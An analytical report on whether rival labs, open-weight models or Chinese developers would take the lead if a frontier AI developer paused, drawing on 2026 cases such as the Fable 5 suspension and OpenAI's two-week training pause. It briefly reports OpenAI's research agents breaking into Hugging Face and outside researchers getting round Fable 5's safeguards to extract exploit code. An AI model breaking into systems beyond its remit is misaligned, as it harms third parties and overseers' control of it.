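
**new catch-up time = old catch-up time ÷ √(1 + fraction of staff added)**

If a rival with 1,000 researchers hired 100 from the leader on the first day of the pause, its catch-up time would fall by six days, from 4.3 months to 4.1. Hiring 300 would cut it by about 16 days. Recruits need time to learn a new lab's systems, so the actual reductions may be smaller.

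The researchers' knowledge could matter more than their number. If one researcher brought an idea worth one ECI point, a rival gaining 14 points a year would save about 26 days, more than it would gain from the 300 extra people. Trade-secret law forbids taking confidential methods to a competitor, but it is hard to stop someone from remembering which approaches failed. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, doesn't enforce clauses that bar employees from joining a rival. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly used such clauses to keep some staff away from competitors for up to a year, longer than the catch-up times estimated here.

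### What people do when AI writes the code

AI agents now do much of the work that would once have required a rival to hire more engineers. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work. But people still set priorities and judged the results, and high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

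The agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but fail 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference, according to OpenAI's November update, as reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

People also remained closely involved at Google DeepMind. AI wrote most of its production code by October 2026, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure measures how often people were involved, not how much they did, so it could include both quick corrections and complete redesigns. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's research and development from end to end.

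The following month, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's progress, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with October's finding, unless AI's contribution grew quickly in between or Kavukcuoglu meant that AI helped with many steps without yet speeding up the whole process.

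*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments, a skill that might seem safer from automation than coding. It used eight unpublished AI research tasks, including selecting training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results but wrote no code. A second agent, always running Claude Opus 4.8, carried out the experiments on one H100 chip. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

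Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They had the same coding agent and the same limits, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and the better or best attempt became the standard for comparison. The measure is

**compute multiplier = expert's chip time ÷ model's chip time, to reach the same score**

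A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert did in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.68 on the seven tasks it would attempt, but its interval runs from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may be no better than the experts. The frontier models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

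The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months. The tasks also gave quick, clear feedback, which research at a frontier lab often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

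None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so this doesn't show that people are more inventive than models. In TasteVal, both models and experts were assigned their problems, so it did not test the ability to decide which problems are worth solving.

Given these results, researchers who mainly run experiments would be less valuable to a successor, because it could use AI for much of that work, perhaps even by buying access to the paused leader's own Opus 5.5. A successor would gain most from hiring the few who choose research directions and know which ideas the leader has already tried. Losing ten of them could set the leader back more than losing a hundred other researchers.

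The researchers' value to a rival may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. If OpenAI meets its target, a rival trying to overtake a paused leader in 2028 might gain more from renting the leader's chips than from hiring its staff.

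## What happened when leading developers held back

No leading developer has yet made a long public pause, so there is no example of another developer taking the lead during one. In the partial cases so far, Anthropic has withheld finished models, a government order cut its customers off from two other models, and OpenAI stopped part of its research for two weeks. Only stopping research is a full pause, because a lab that withholds a model can keep improving it privately, and a lab that loses customers for a month still has its researchers and chips.

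### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Both went offline worldwide three days after their release.

According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad because the Pentagon had labelled the company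 a supply-chain risk in March.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the test on weaker models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. If so, the ability to find them was still on the market after Fable 5 went offline. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it tested, so others could check.

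After customers lost access to Fable 5, the strongest model still on sale was probably another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8. It was narrowly ahead of GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index five days before the order, and Anthropic said in its 12 June statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), that its other models would stay available. Customers who wanted the next-best model therefore probably didn't have to change supplier.

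OpenAI, the rival best placed to benefit, was also restricted for part of the time. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes the first time the US government asked for a model's release to be limited before launch. From 26 June, only around 20 government-approved companies could use GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Everyone else had to wait until 9 July, eight days after Fable 5 returned. June 2026 is therefore a poor guide to what happens when only the leader holds back.

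### Where the customers went

Four sets of usage data cover the shutdown. OpenRouter and Vercel pass developers' requests to many companies' models and count tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Ramp and Slash handle business payments, so they can see which AI companies their customers pay. The OpenRouter figures come from a blog analysis, *Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026), and the others come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) and Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026).

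| Data | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Share of tokens, 9–15 June to 23–29 June | 20.7% to 17.6% | 2.9% to 4.5% |
| Vercel | Share of spending, May to June | 65% to 61% | 13.3% to 16.1% |
| Ramp | Share of businesses paying the company, May to June | 41.0% to 42.4% | 39.6% to 39.5% |
| Slash | Share of card spending on AI, spring to the 30 days ending 24 June | About 86% to 55% | About 11% to 42% |

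Three of the four show Anthropic losing share, but the loss is smaller than it looks. On OpenRouter, the starting week was the week Fable 5 came out. Anthropic's share had been 19.1 percent the week before, and total traffic then grew by about a third. In the last week of June, Anthropic's traffic was 5 percent below its peak but over 20 percent above its level before the release.

Vercel's figures are similar. Total spending through its service grew by 27 percent in June, so spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 19 percent even though their share fell from 65 to 61 percent. Spending on OpenAI's models grew by roughly half. Anthropic's share in June was about the same as in April, which suggests that May was unusually good for the company.

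Slash reports by far the largest swing, but its figure is the least reliable. More than half of the 30 days it covers came before the shutdown. The swing then reversed in July. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's share at 67.9 percent, up from 47.6 percent for all of June, and OpenAI's at 30.0 percent, down from 49.9 percent. That would fit customers returning with Fable 5, but Slash's index of AI spending also doubled that month, and Slash warns that occasional large bills make its figures volatile.

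Among the software companies and start-ups in Slash's data that spent significantly on either Anthropic or OpenAI, 23 percent used both in June, up from 9 percent in May. Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) describes a market with little lock-in, where 52 percent of the businesses that use either supplier use both. Ramp's measure in the table counts a business as an Anthropic customer if it pays Anthropic anything, so it would not show the change if a firm kept its subscription but sent most of its work to OpenAI.

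The blog analysis of OpenRouter names a different winner, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. GLM models rose from nothing to 6.7 percent of tokens in two weeks, more than twice the share that Anthropic lost. (The starting point of zero is wrong. The same blog's daily figures put an older GLM model at between 1 and 2 percent.)

The timing suggests that the shutdown wasn't the main cause of the rise in GLM traffic. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order. On the three days in between, GLM traffic was below its usual 63 billion tokens a day. It jumped to 262 billion on the day of the announcement and 600 billion the day after. If developers had been looking for a substitute for Fable 5, some should have turned to the older GLM model over those three days, although two of the days were a weekend. GLM-5.2 also cost about a fifth as much as Opus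 4.8, so it would probably have attracted users anyway.

The clearest sign of harm is in Anthropic's revenue. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, and then rebounded. Annualised revenue rose 38 percent, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Some investors had hoped for more than $80 billion.

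OpenAI's clearest gain came after the outage. Its annualised revenue grew by 35 percent between the start of July and late August, to over $40 billion. Hammond's sources credit GPT-5.6 for the growth. By then Fable 5 was back on sale, at about twice the price of Sol, the main version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI seems to have won more business by releasing a strong, cheaper model than it did while Anthropic's best model was unavailable.

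Fable 5 was also a small part of what Anthropic sold. In the month covered by Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, after the model's return, it made up 6 percent of the Anthropic tokens that businesses bought and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic models. At that rate, 18 days without it would cost Anthropic about 7 percent of one month's sales, even if no customers switched to another Anthropic model. Early demand may have been stronger. Vercel counted 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 to Opus 4.8 in Fable 5's first four days, and when Fable 5 returned, it had tighter usage limits and a safety filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often.

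So most customers had used the missing model for at most three days, and could fall back on one that had been the best on the market a week earlier. Neither would be true if a leader stopped developing models for a year. Its whole product range would age while rivals released better models, giving customers much more reason to leave. The order also did not stop Anthropic from training new models, though the licence requirement did cover its foreign employees.

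### Models that Anthropic kept back

Anthropic first withheld a model in the summer of 2022, when it decided not to release an early version of Claude. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and by the time Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, ChatGPT was the best-known chatbot. Anthropic lost a chance to reach the public first, but the episode is weak evidence about how holding back affects capability. Anthropic kept doing research during the delay, and OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT months before the launch. In the November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

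The second case is better documented. In April 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Mythos, that was very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. The public first got a model of this class about two months later, when Fable 5 came out. (The four months that Constantin counted presumably include time before the April announcement.)

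OpenAI copied Anthropic's restricted release before it had matched Anthropic's model. On 30 April it announced GPT-5.5 Cyber, a tool for testing and breaking into computer systems, and offered it only to "critical cyber defenders" who applied with their credentials. Sam Altman had criticised Anthropic for taking the same approach (AI Law Wiki, *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026*, 2026).

GPT-5.5 Cyber probably wasn't Mythos's equal. Two months later, Anthropic still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic was assessing its own product, so an outside opinion is more useful. On 12 July, the programmer Simon Willison called GPT-5.6 Sol "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model" and linked the new competition to Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 in its paid plans for another week (Willison, 2026).

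How long OpenAI took depends on which version of GPT-5.6 counts. The company had been showing the model to the government for about a month before the limited preview on 26 June, so it had some version by late May.

| OpenAI's match for Mythos | Date in 2026 | Time since Anthropic limited access in April |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 shown to the government | Late May | 4 to 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview | 26 June | 8 to 12 weeks |
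| GPT-5.6 on general release | 9 July | 10 to 14 weeks |

The government's request accounts for some of the last step, since OpenAI might otherwise have released the model in June. A model in the same class can also still be weaker. After both models were on sale, Ramp still called Fable 5 the best on the market and described Sol as "highly performant".

This is the best evidence so far on how quickly a rival can match a withheld model, and two to three months fits the catch-up times estimated earlier for firms with similar resources. But it does not measure how OpenAI would respond to a pause. Training a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI had very likely started GPT-5.6 before it knew Anthropic would withhold Mythos.

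Anthropic had also continued its research, and had moved from April's Mythos to Mythos 5 by the time GPT-5.6 reached the public. So OpenAI filled the gap in the market but didn't take a secure lead. If Anthropic had stopped research in April as well, GPT-5.6 might have put OpenAI ahead by July.

Some of the replacement models were also as restricted as the original. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.5 Cyber by choice and to GPT-5.6 because the government asked. The Information reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer during the preview. Whether a new leader keeps such restrictions matters to anyone worried that a less careful lab will take over from a careful one. OpenAI kept them for a couple of weeks, then released GPT-5.6 to everyone, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5.

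### OpenAI's two weeks in August

OpenAI is the only leading lab known to have stopped capability research for safety reasons. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, it shut off the research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them gradually under tighter security. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when it must add safeguards or stop. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level.

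OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and whatever earned a high score is reinforced. OpenAI used the time to test its research systems for weaknesses and extend its monitoring. At publication, its largest planned RL run was still on hold, as was a significant part of the other work on Astra. Safety research was due to restart first.

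Anthropic didn't follow. Days earlier, it had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

Shortly after OpenAI paused part of its research, its GPT-6 Astra edged past Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to become the top-scoring model on the ECI. If rivals quickly and completely replaced a leader that paused, Anthropic should have pulled ahead.

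The result is less impressive than it sounds. At 14 points a year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point, far too little to show up in ECI scores. OpenAI also kept doing smaller training runs and didn't mention stopping pretraining in its announcement. Astra already existed, so the pause could delay its release, but any damage to later models would take longer to appear.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was the leader at the time. Anthropic was ahead in early August based on models on sale, but OpenAI may have been ahead if private models are counted and nobody else had one as strong as Astra. A pause by a runner-up does not leave the top position open, so the replaceability premise describes this case only if OpenAI was the leader.

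OpenAI's new monitoring may delay its research more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If every research chip had that overhead, OpenAI would have 83 percent as much compute left for research. Under Gan's rule that research speed rises with the square root of compute, OpenAI would work about 9 percent more slowly and lose four and a half weeks over a year. The real loss must be smaller, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its research this way. But a permanent safeguard that caused half that loss would still delay OpenAI more over a year than a single two-week pause.

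Observers noticed a more general lull that month. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a yellow flag in a motor race, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Siegler's possible explanations, besides caution, included cost-cutting before the labs went public and a shortage of chips. Sceptics suspected that the leaders wanted regulation that would keep newcomers out.

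If the lull began after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July, it lasted a little over five weeks. No third lab took the frontier in that time. Google was the obvious candidate, but Siegler thought it had fallen behind again by then, and its Gemini 4 releases began only around the end of September. August is better evidence of how far behind the third lab was than of how labs react to a rival's pause, because both leaders held something back for reasons that outsiders can't separate.

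### The 14-day wait

Anthropic's 14-day limit on self-improvement, announced in November 2026, is the most recent case and the hardest to learn from. It delays only the use of a much stronger model to build the next one, and other research continues during the wait. Even if a wait stopped all progress, it would set Anthropic back about half a point on the ECI, the same as OpenAI's two weeks.

Rivals have had little time to respond. Mowshowitz, in a commentary dated 2 December, says OpenAI also wants to pace development, but that doesn't commit it to a waiting period. A rival would also gain little from speeding up to exploit such a short gap. The case will become much more informative if Anthropic lengthens the wait to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants written into law and others don't match it.

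### Who replaced whom

| Case | What the lab held back | How long | Who filled the gap | How completely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude, 2022 | A finished model | Summer 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI, with ChatGPT | Fully, in public attention |
| Mythos, April 2026 | General access to a finished model | About 2 months | OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 after 2 to 3 months | A similar class of model, but no settled lead |
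| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | All customer access, by government order | 18 days | Probably Anthropic's own older models first, then OpenAI and Z.ai | A small and mostly temporary loss of customers |
| OpenAI's RL training, August 2026 | Part of its research | 2 weeks, and longer for the largest run | Nobody visibly | OpenAI soon led the ECI |
| The lull of August 2026 | New frontier models | About 5 weeks | Anthropic, then OpenAI | No third lab took the lead |
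| Anthropic's wait, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to build the next | 14 days each time | Too early to say | Too early to say |

In the 2022 and Mythos cases, the leading developer withheld a release, and in the June case it lost customers. Only OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's 14-day wait involved research, and they were the shortest of the cases. The cases therefore provide fair evidence of how quickly a rival can match a model that the leader is not selling, but almost none of how quickly a rival would pass a leader that had stopped its research.

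Customers can move within days, but in June few of them moved for good. A comparable model took two to three months to appear. That interval matters more for the replaceability premise, which concerns the most capable model, but it may be too long or too short as a forecast. It includes a delay the government requested, and it starts from Anthropic's announcement in April, when OpenAI was already well on its way. However, Anthropic kept improving the model it withheld, so the target was not fixed.

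The premise can hold even if OpenAI didn't react. If OpenAI was going to release GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 whatever Anthropic did, withholding Mythos delayed public access to that level of capability by two or three months at most. That would be a real but limited gain, and the Glasswing partners used the time to fix software.

Whenever Anthropic or OpenAI left a gap at the frontier, the other filled it. Less advanced labs also tried to fill these gaps. Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in the second week of July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). SpaceXAI then had its fastest growth in business customers for a year, but reached only 4 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data. Neither company took the frontier. Cheap Chinese models gained a lot of traffic in June but very little revenue. On Vercel's service, open-weight models handled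 29 percent of tokens but accounted for less than 4 percent of spending.

All of the 2026 cases come from about eight months when Anthropic and OpenAI were close together and ahead of everyone else. Google's models are now near the top of some rankings, so if a leading developer held back in 2027, either of two others might plausibly take its place. The next test, already under way, is Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. It is a bigger sacrifice than any lab has made so far, but its effect on the rankings will show only when the delayed models come out.

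## Whether open-weight models could take the lead

Cheap open-weight models gained traffic while Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, and the best known of them, GLM-5.2, was Chinese. If an American leader paused, an open-weight model or a Chinese developer might take its place. These possibilities are distinct, because a Chinese lab could take the lead without releasing its model's weights, and an American lab could take it with an open-weight model.

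In practice, open-weight developers and Chinese developers overlap heavily. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases between January 2025 and August 2026, and nine are Chinese. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss, which came out in August 2025, two days before the company's closed model GPT-5. The larger version of gpt-oss scored 139.6 on the ECI, about ten points below GPT-5's 150.0.

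### Which Chinese labs keep their best models closed

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that Chinese labs seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly. In September 2025, for example, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. By Epoch AI's figures, though, Qwen3-Max was no better than an open-weight Qwen model from July, with a score of 145.28 compared with 145.26.

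More recent evidence, however, shows that Chinese companies were still publishing models close to the best in China. In August 2026, Polyakova described Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Max as open-weight. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August. Any of these companies may have a better model in private, as American labs do.

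That could change quickly. In a joint report on Chinese AI models published in November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees note that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A ban on publishing weights would leave open-weight models further behind without slowing Chinese research.

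### How far behind they are

Most estimates give these gaps in calendar time, counted from the day the leading side first reached the follower's score. Epoch AI uses the ECI to compare Chinese models with American ones and open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the newest figures, which are based on an Artificial Analysis index designed to keep one scale over several years.

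| Follower | Lag | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | 4 months on average | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, on task length | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
| Open-weight models, on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
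| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |

Chinese models trail by an average of seven months and open-weight models by four, even though the best open-weight models are Chinese, mainly because the averages cover different years. If the best open-weight model is Chinese, the best Chinese model can't be further behind than the best open-weight model, so Raschka's figures put China's lag at three months or less in December 2026. Other estimates are longer. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November, Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

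The lag also depends on when it is measured. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Moonshot hadn't released anything better by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Among earlier open-weight flagships, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95.

Open-weight models may be further behind than their scores on public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not. Results published by companies also need caution, because each company chooses which benchmarks to report. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01,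 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

Extrapolating the gap has already failed once. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026) drew a trend line in June through open-weight models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the date seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. When Raschka published on that date, the lag was three months.

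### If only one American firm paused

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly as good as the model Anthropic was selling in September, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger closed models since then. If Anthropic paused, Moonshot could pass it and still be in third place. To take the lead, Moonshot would also have to overtake OpenAI and Google, which have far more chips and would still be developing new models.

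Mozilla's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. The length of task that open-weight models can do has been doubling every 3.9 months, and for closed models every 5.5. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a closed-model doubling. If every closed lab stopped, open-weight models would need

**0.8 × 3.9 = 3.1 months**

to draw level. If the closed labs as a group kept their pace, open-weight models would gain only the difference between the two speeds, and would need

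**0.8 ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) = about 11 months**

A pause by one firm barely changes the second figure as long as another closed lab sets the same pace. The 11-month estimate is probably too short, since it relies on the same kind of extrapolation as Dborin's line. Epoch AI found in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the lag had widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

An open-weight model could take the lead only if all the leading American labs paused, not just the leader, while Chinese labs carried on, and if the pause lasted longer than the Chinese labs needed to catch up. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could order such a pause now with almost no preparation, so a halt across the American labs is plausible.

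The new leader would also have to keep publishing its weights. A follower has good reasons to publish them, because free models attract users and push down the leader's prices. A company with the best model would be giving away something it could sell at a high price, and its government might regard the weights as a military asset. So even if every American lab stopped, the most likely Chinese successor might be a closed model.

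An open-weight model could also take the lead, though this is less likely, if an American lab published the weights of its best model or a thief stole them and posted them online. Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, which suggests that big American companies will release strong open-weight models, but Ergo matched a closed model that was almost six months old.

### Whether followers slow down when the leader stops

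Part of the case for an American pause is that Chinese labs depend on American models. The main mechanism is distillation, in which a lab sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab doesn't need the stronger model's weights, but it does need a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. Distillation lets it skip much of the trial and error that the stronger model's developer needed to learn what good answers look like.

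American labs forbid competitors to distill their models, but the House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to do it. One of the report's five findings is that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic agrees, and believes that stopping distillation and closing the gaps in export controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. That is several times the present gap, so Anthropic must think that distillation and export-control evasion account for much of China's progress. Anthropic sells models that compete with the Chinese ones, and it does not estimate the effect of distillation separately.

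Nobody seems to have measured that share well. In *America First*, mtslive looked for evidence on whether Chinese progress follows American progress and found only a few suggestive posts on X and one researcher's rough estimate. mtslive still finds it plausible that pacing American models would slow open models everywhere, but calls this speculation. The essay also notes that American labs have adopted several techniques that Chinese labs invented, which suggests that Chinese labs do more than copy.

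Claude Mythos Preview provides an accidental test of how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in April 2026, so Chinese labs couldn't buy access and distil it. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that month that China would have to steal the model even to learn what it could do. If Chinese labs relied mainly on distillation, they should have been unusually slow to match it. Yet in September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The lag was about five months, no longer than usual in cybersecurity.

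The test is imperfect because Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were on general sale from July, so Z.ai could have learned from them. But Fable 5's filters would have blocked many of the most useful prompts, and Z.ai had little time before it released GLM-5.3 in August. I take this as modest evidence against the strongest claims about copying.

The AI Futures Project argues that pacing American labs would also slow Chinese ones. This argument is strongest if every American lab takes part. If Anthropic alone stopped, Chinese developers could distil OpenAI's and Google's newer models instead and would barely slow down. Even in a general pause, they could keep distilling the American models already on sale until they nearly matched them. Distillation is therefore a reason to expect Chinese developers to overtake American labs more slowly, but they could still do so.

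### How many chips China has

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch puts the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, so the Chinese share is roughly one million, a little less than Anthropic alone was using. This leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smugglers may have brought over 100,000 chips into China in 2024, but Epoch doubts that the total reaches the millions needed to close much of the gap.

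Parrack, writing for Forethought, estimates that the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, and Wang estimates about seven times. Epoch's ownership figures show a larger gap, with the five biggest American owners alone having about 14 times as much as China. Parrack calculates that if China used half its computing power for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for running AI systems.

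A country short of chips can still build one very good model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can give a single high-priority project what it needs, and that the shortage mainly limits how many companies can compete and how widely they can offer their models.

Parrack's first objection to the Forethought argument is that China might pool its chips while the United States couldn't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* similarly argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough computing power in one lab. At the end of 2025, pooling every known chip in China would have given one lab about as much computing power as Anthropic. If China's stock tripled during 2026, the pooled lab would have about 3 million H100 equivalents, compared with the 7 million that forecasters expect OpenAI to have. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would do research about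 two thirds as fast as OpenAI.

That pace is fast enough to overtake the American industry if all of it stopped, but not if only one firm did. Pooling chips would also mean taking them from Alibaba and other companies that use them to make money. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI for industry and public services and aren't aiming at artificial general intelligence. They might change their minds if the Americans stopped and China had a chance to take the lead.

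Parrack's second objection is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. By April, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200 chip, which is more advanced than those it could previously export there. Chinese chip production is a slower threat. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Polyakova mentions a forecast that Huawei could meet half of China's own demand by 2028. Both can be true because Chinese demand is far smaller than Nvidia's worldwide sales.

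The third objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. The public gap is about three months and both sides have unreleased models, so Washington could easily misjudge how long it could safely wait. A large advantage in chips would let American labs regain the lead, as the earlier calculation for a six-month lead showed, but only if they kept that advantage. Parrack also warns that an American lead is worth little while China can steal model weights, and counts the time to improve security as a benefit of pacing.

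### Taking the users without taking the lead

American companies adopt open-weight models for reasons that have little to do with which model is best. The House chairmen found that price, freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that no American open-weight model offered the same combination. By Polyakova's comparison, DeepSeek charges about 28 cents for V4 Flash output that costs $25 from Anthropic's best coding model.

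IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports what companies told the investigation about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months, though it could drop most of the others more easily.

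Fortune (2026) reported in July that the coding company Cursor had used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, and that the start-up Lindy had reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek's. Open-weight models sometimes appeal because they have fewer restrictions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the clean-up required a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and GLM-5.2 was the one that worked.

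The shift looks larger in usage figures than in spending figures. *China's cheap AI flood* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese models handled more than four times as many tokens as American ones on OpenRouter by July. That seems too high for the service as a whole, because Anthropic and OpenAI alone had 22 percent of its tokens in late June. Fortune (2026) reported in August that only 6.1 percent of businesses that spent money on AI in Ramp's data paid for platforms that serve open and Chinese models. Airbnb told CNBC that it relied mainly on American models and made limited use of Chinese ones.

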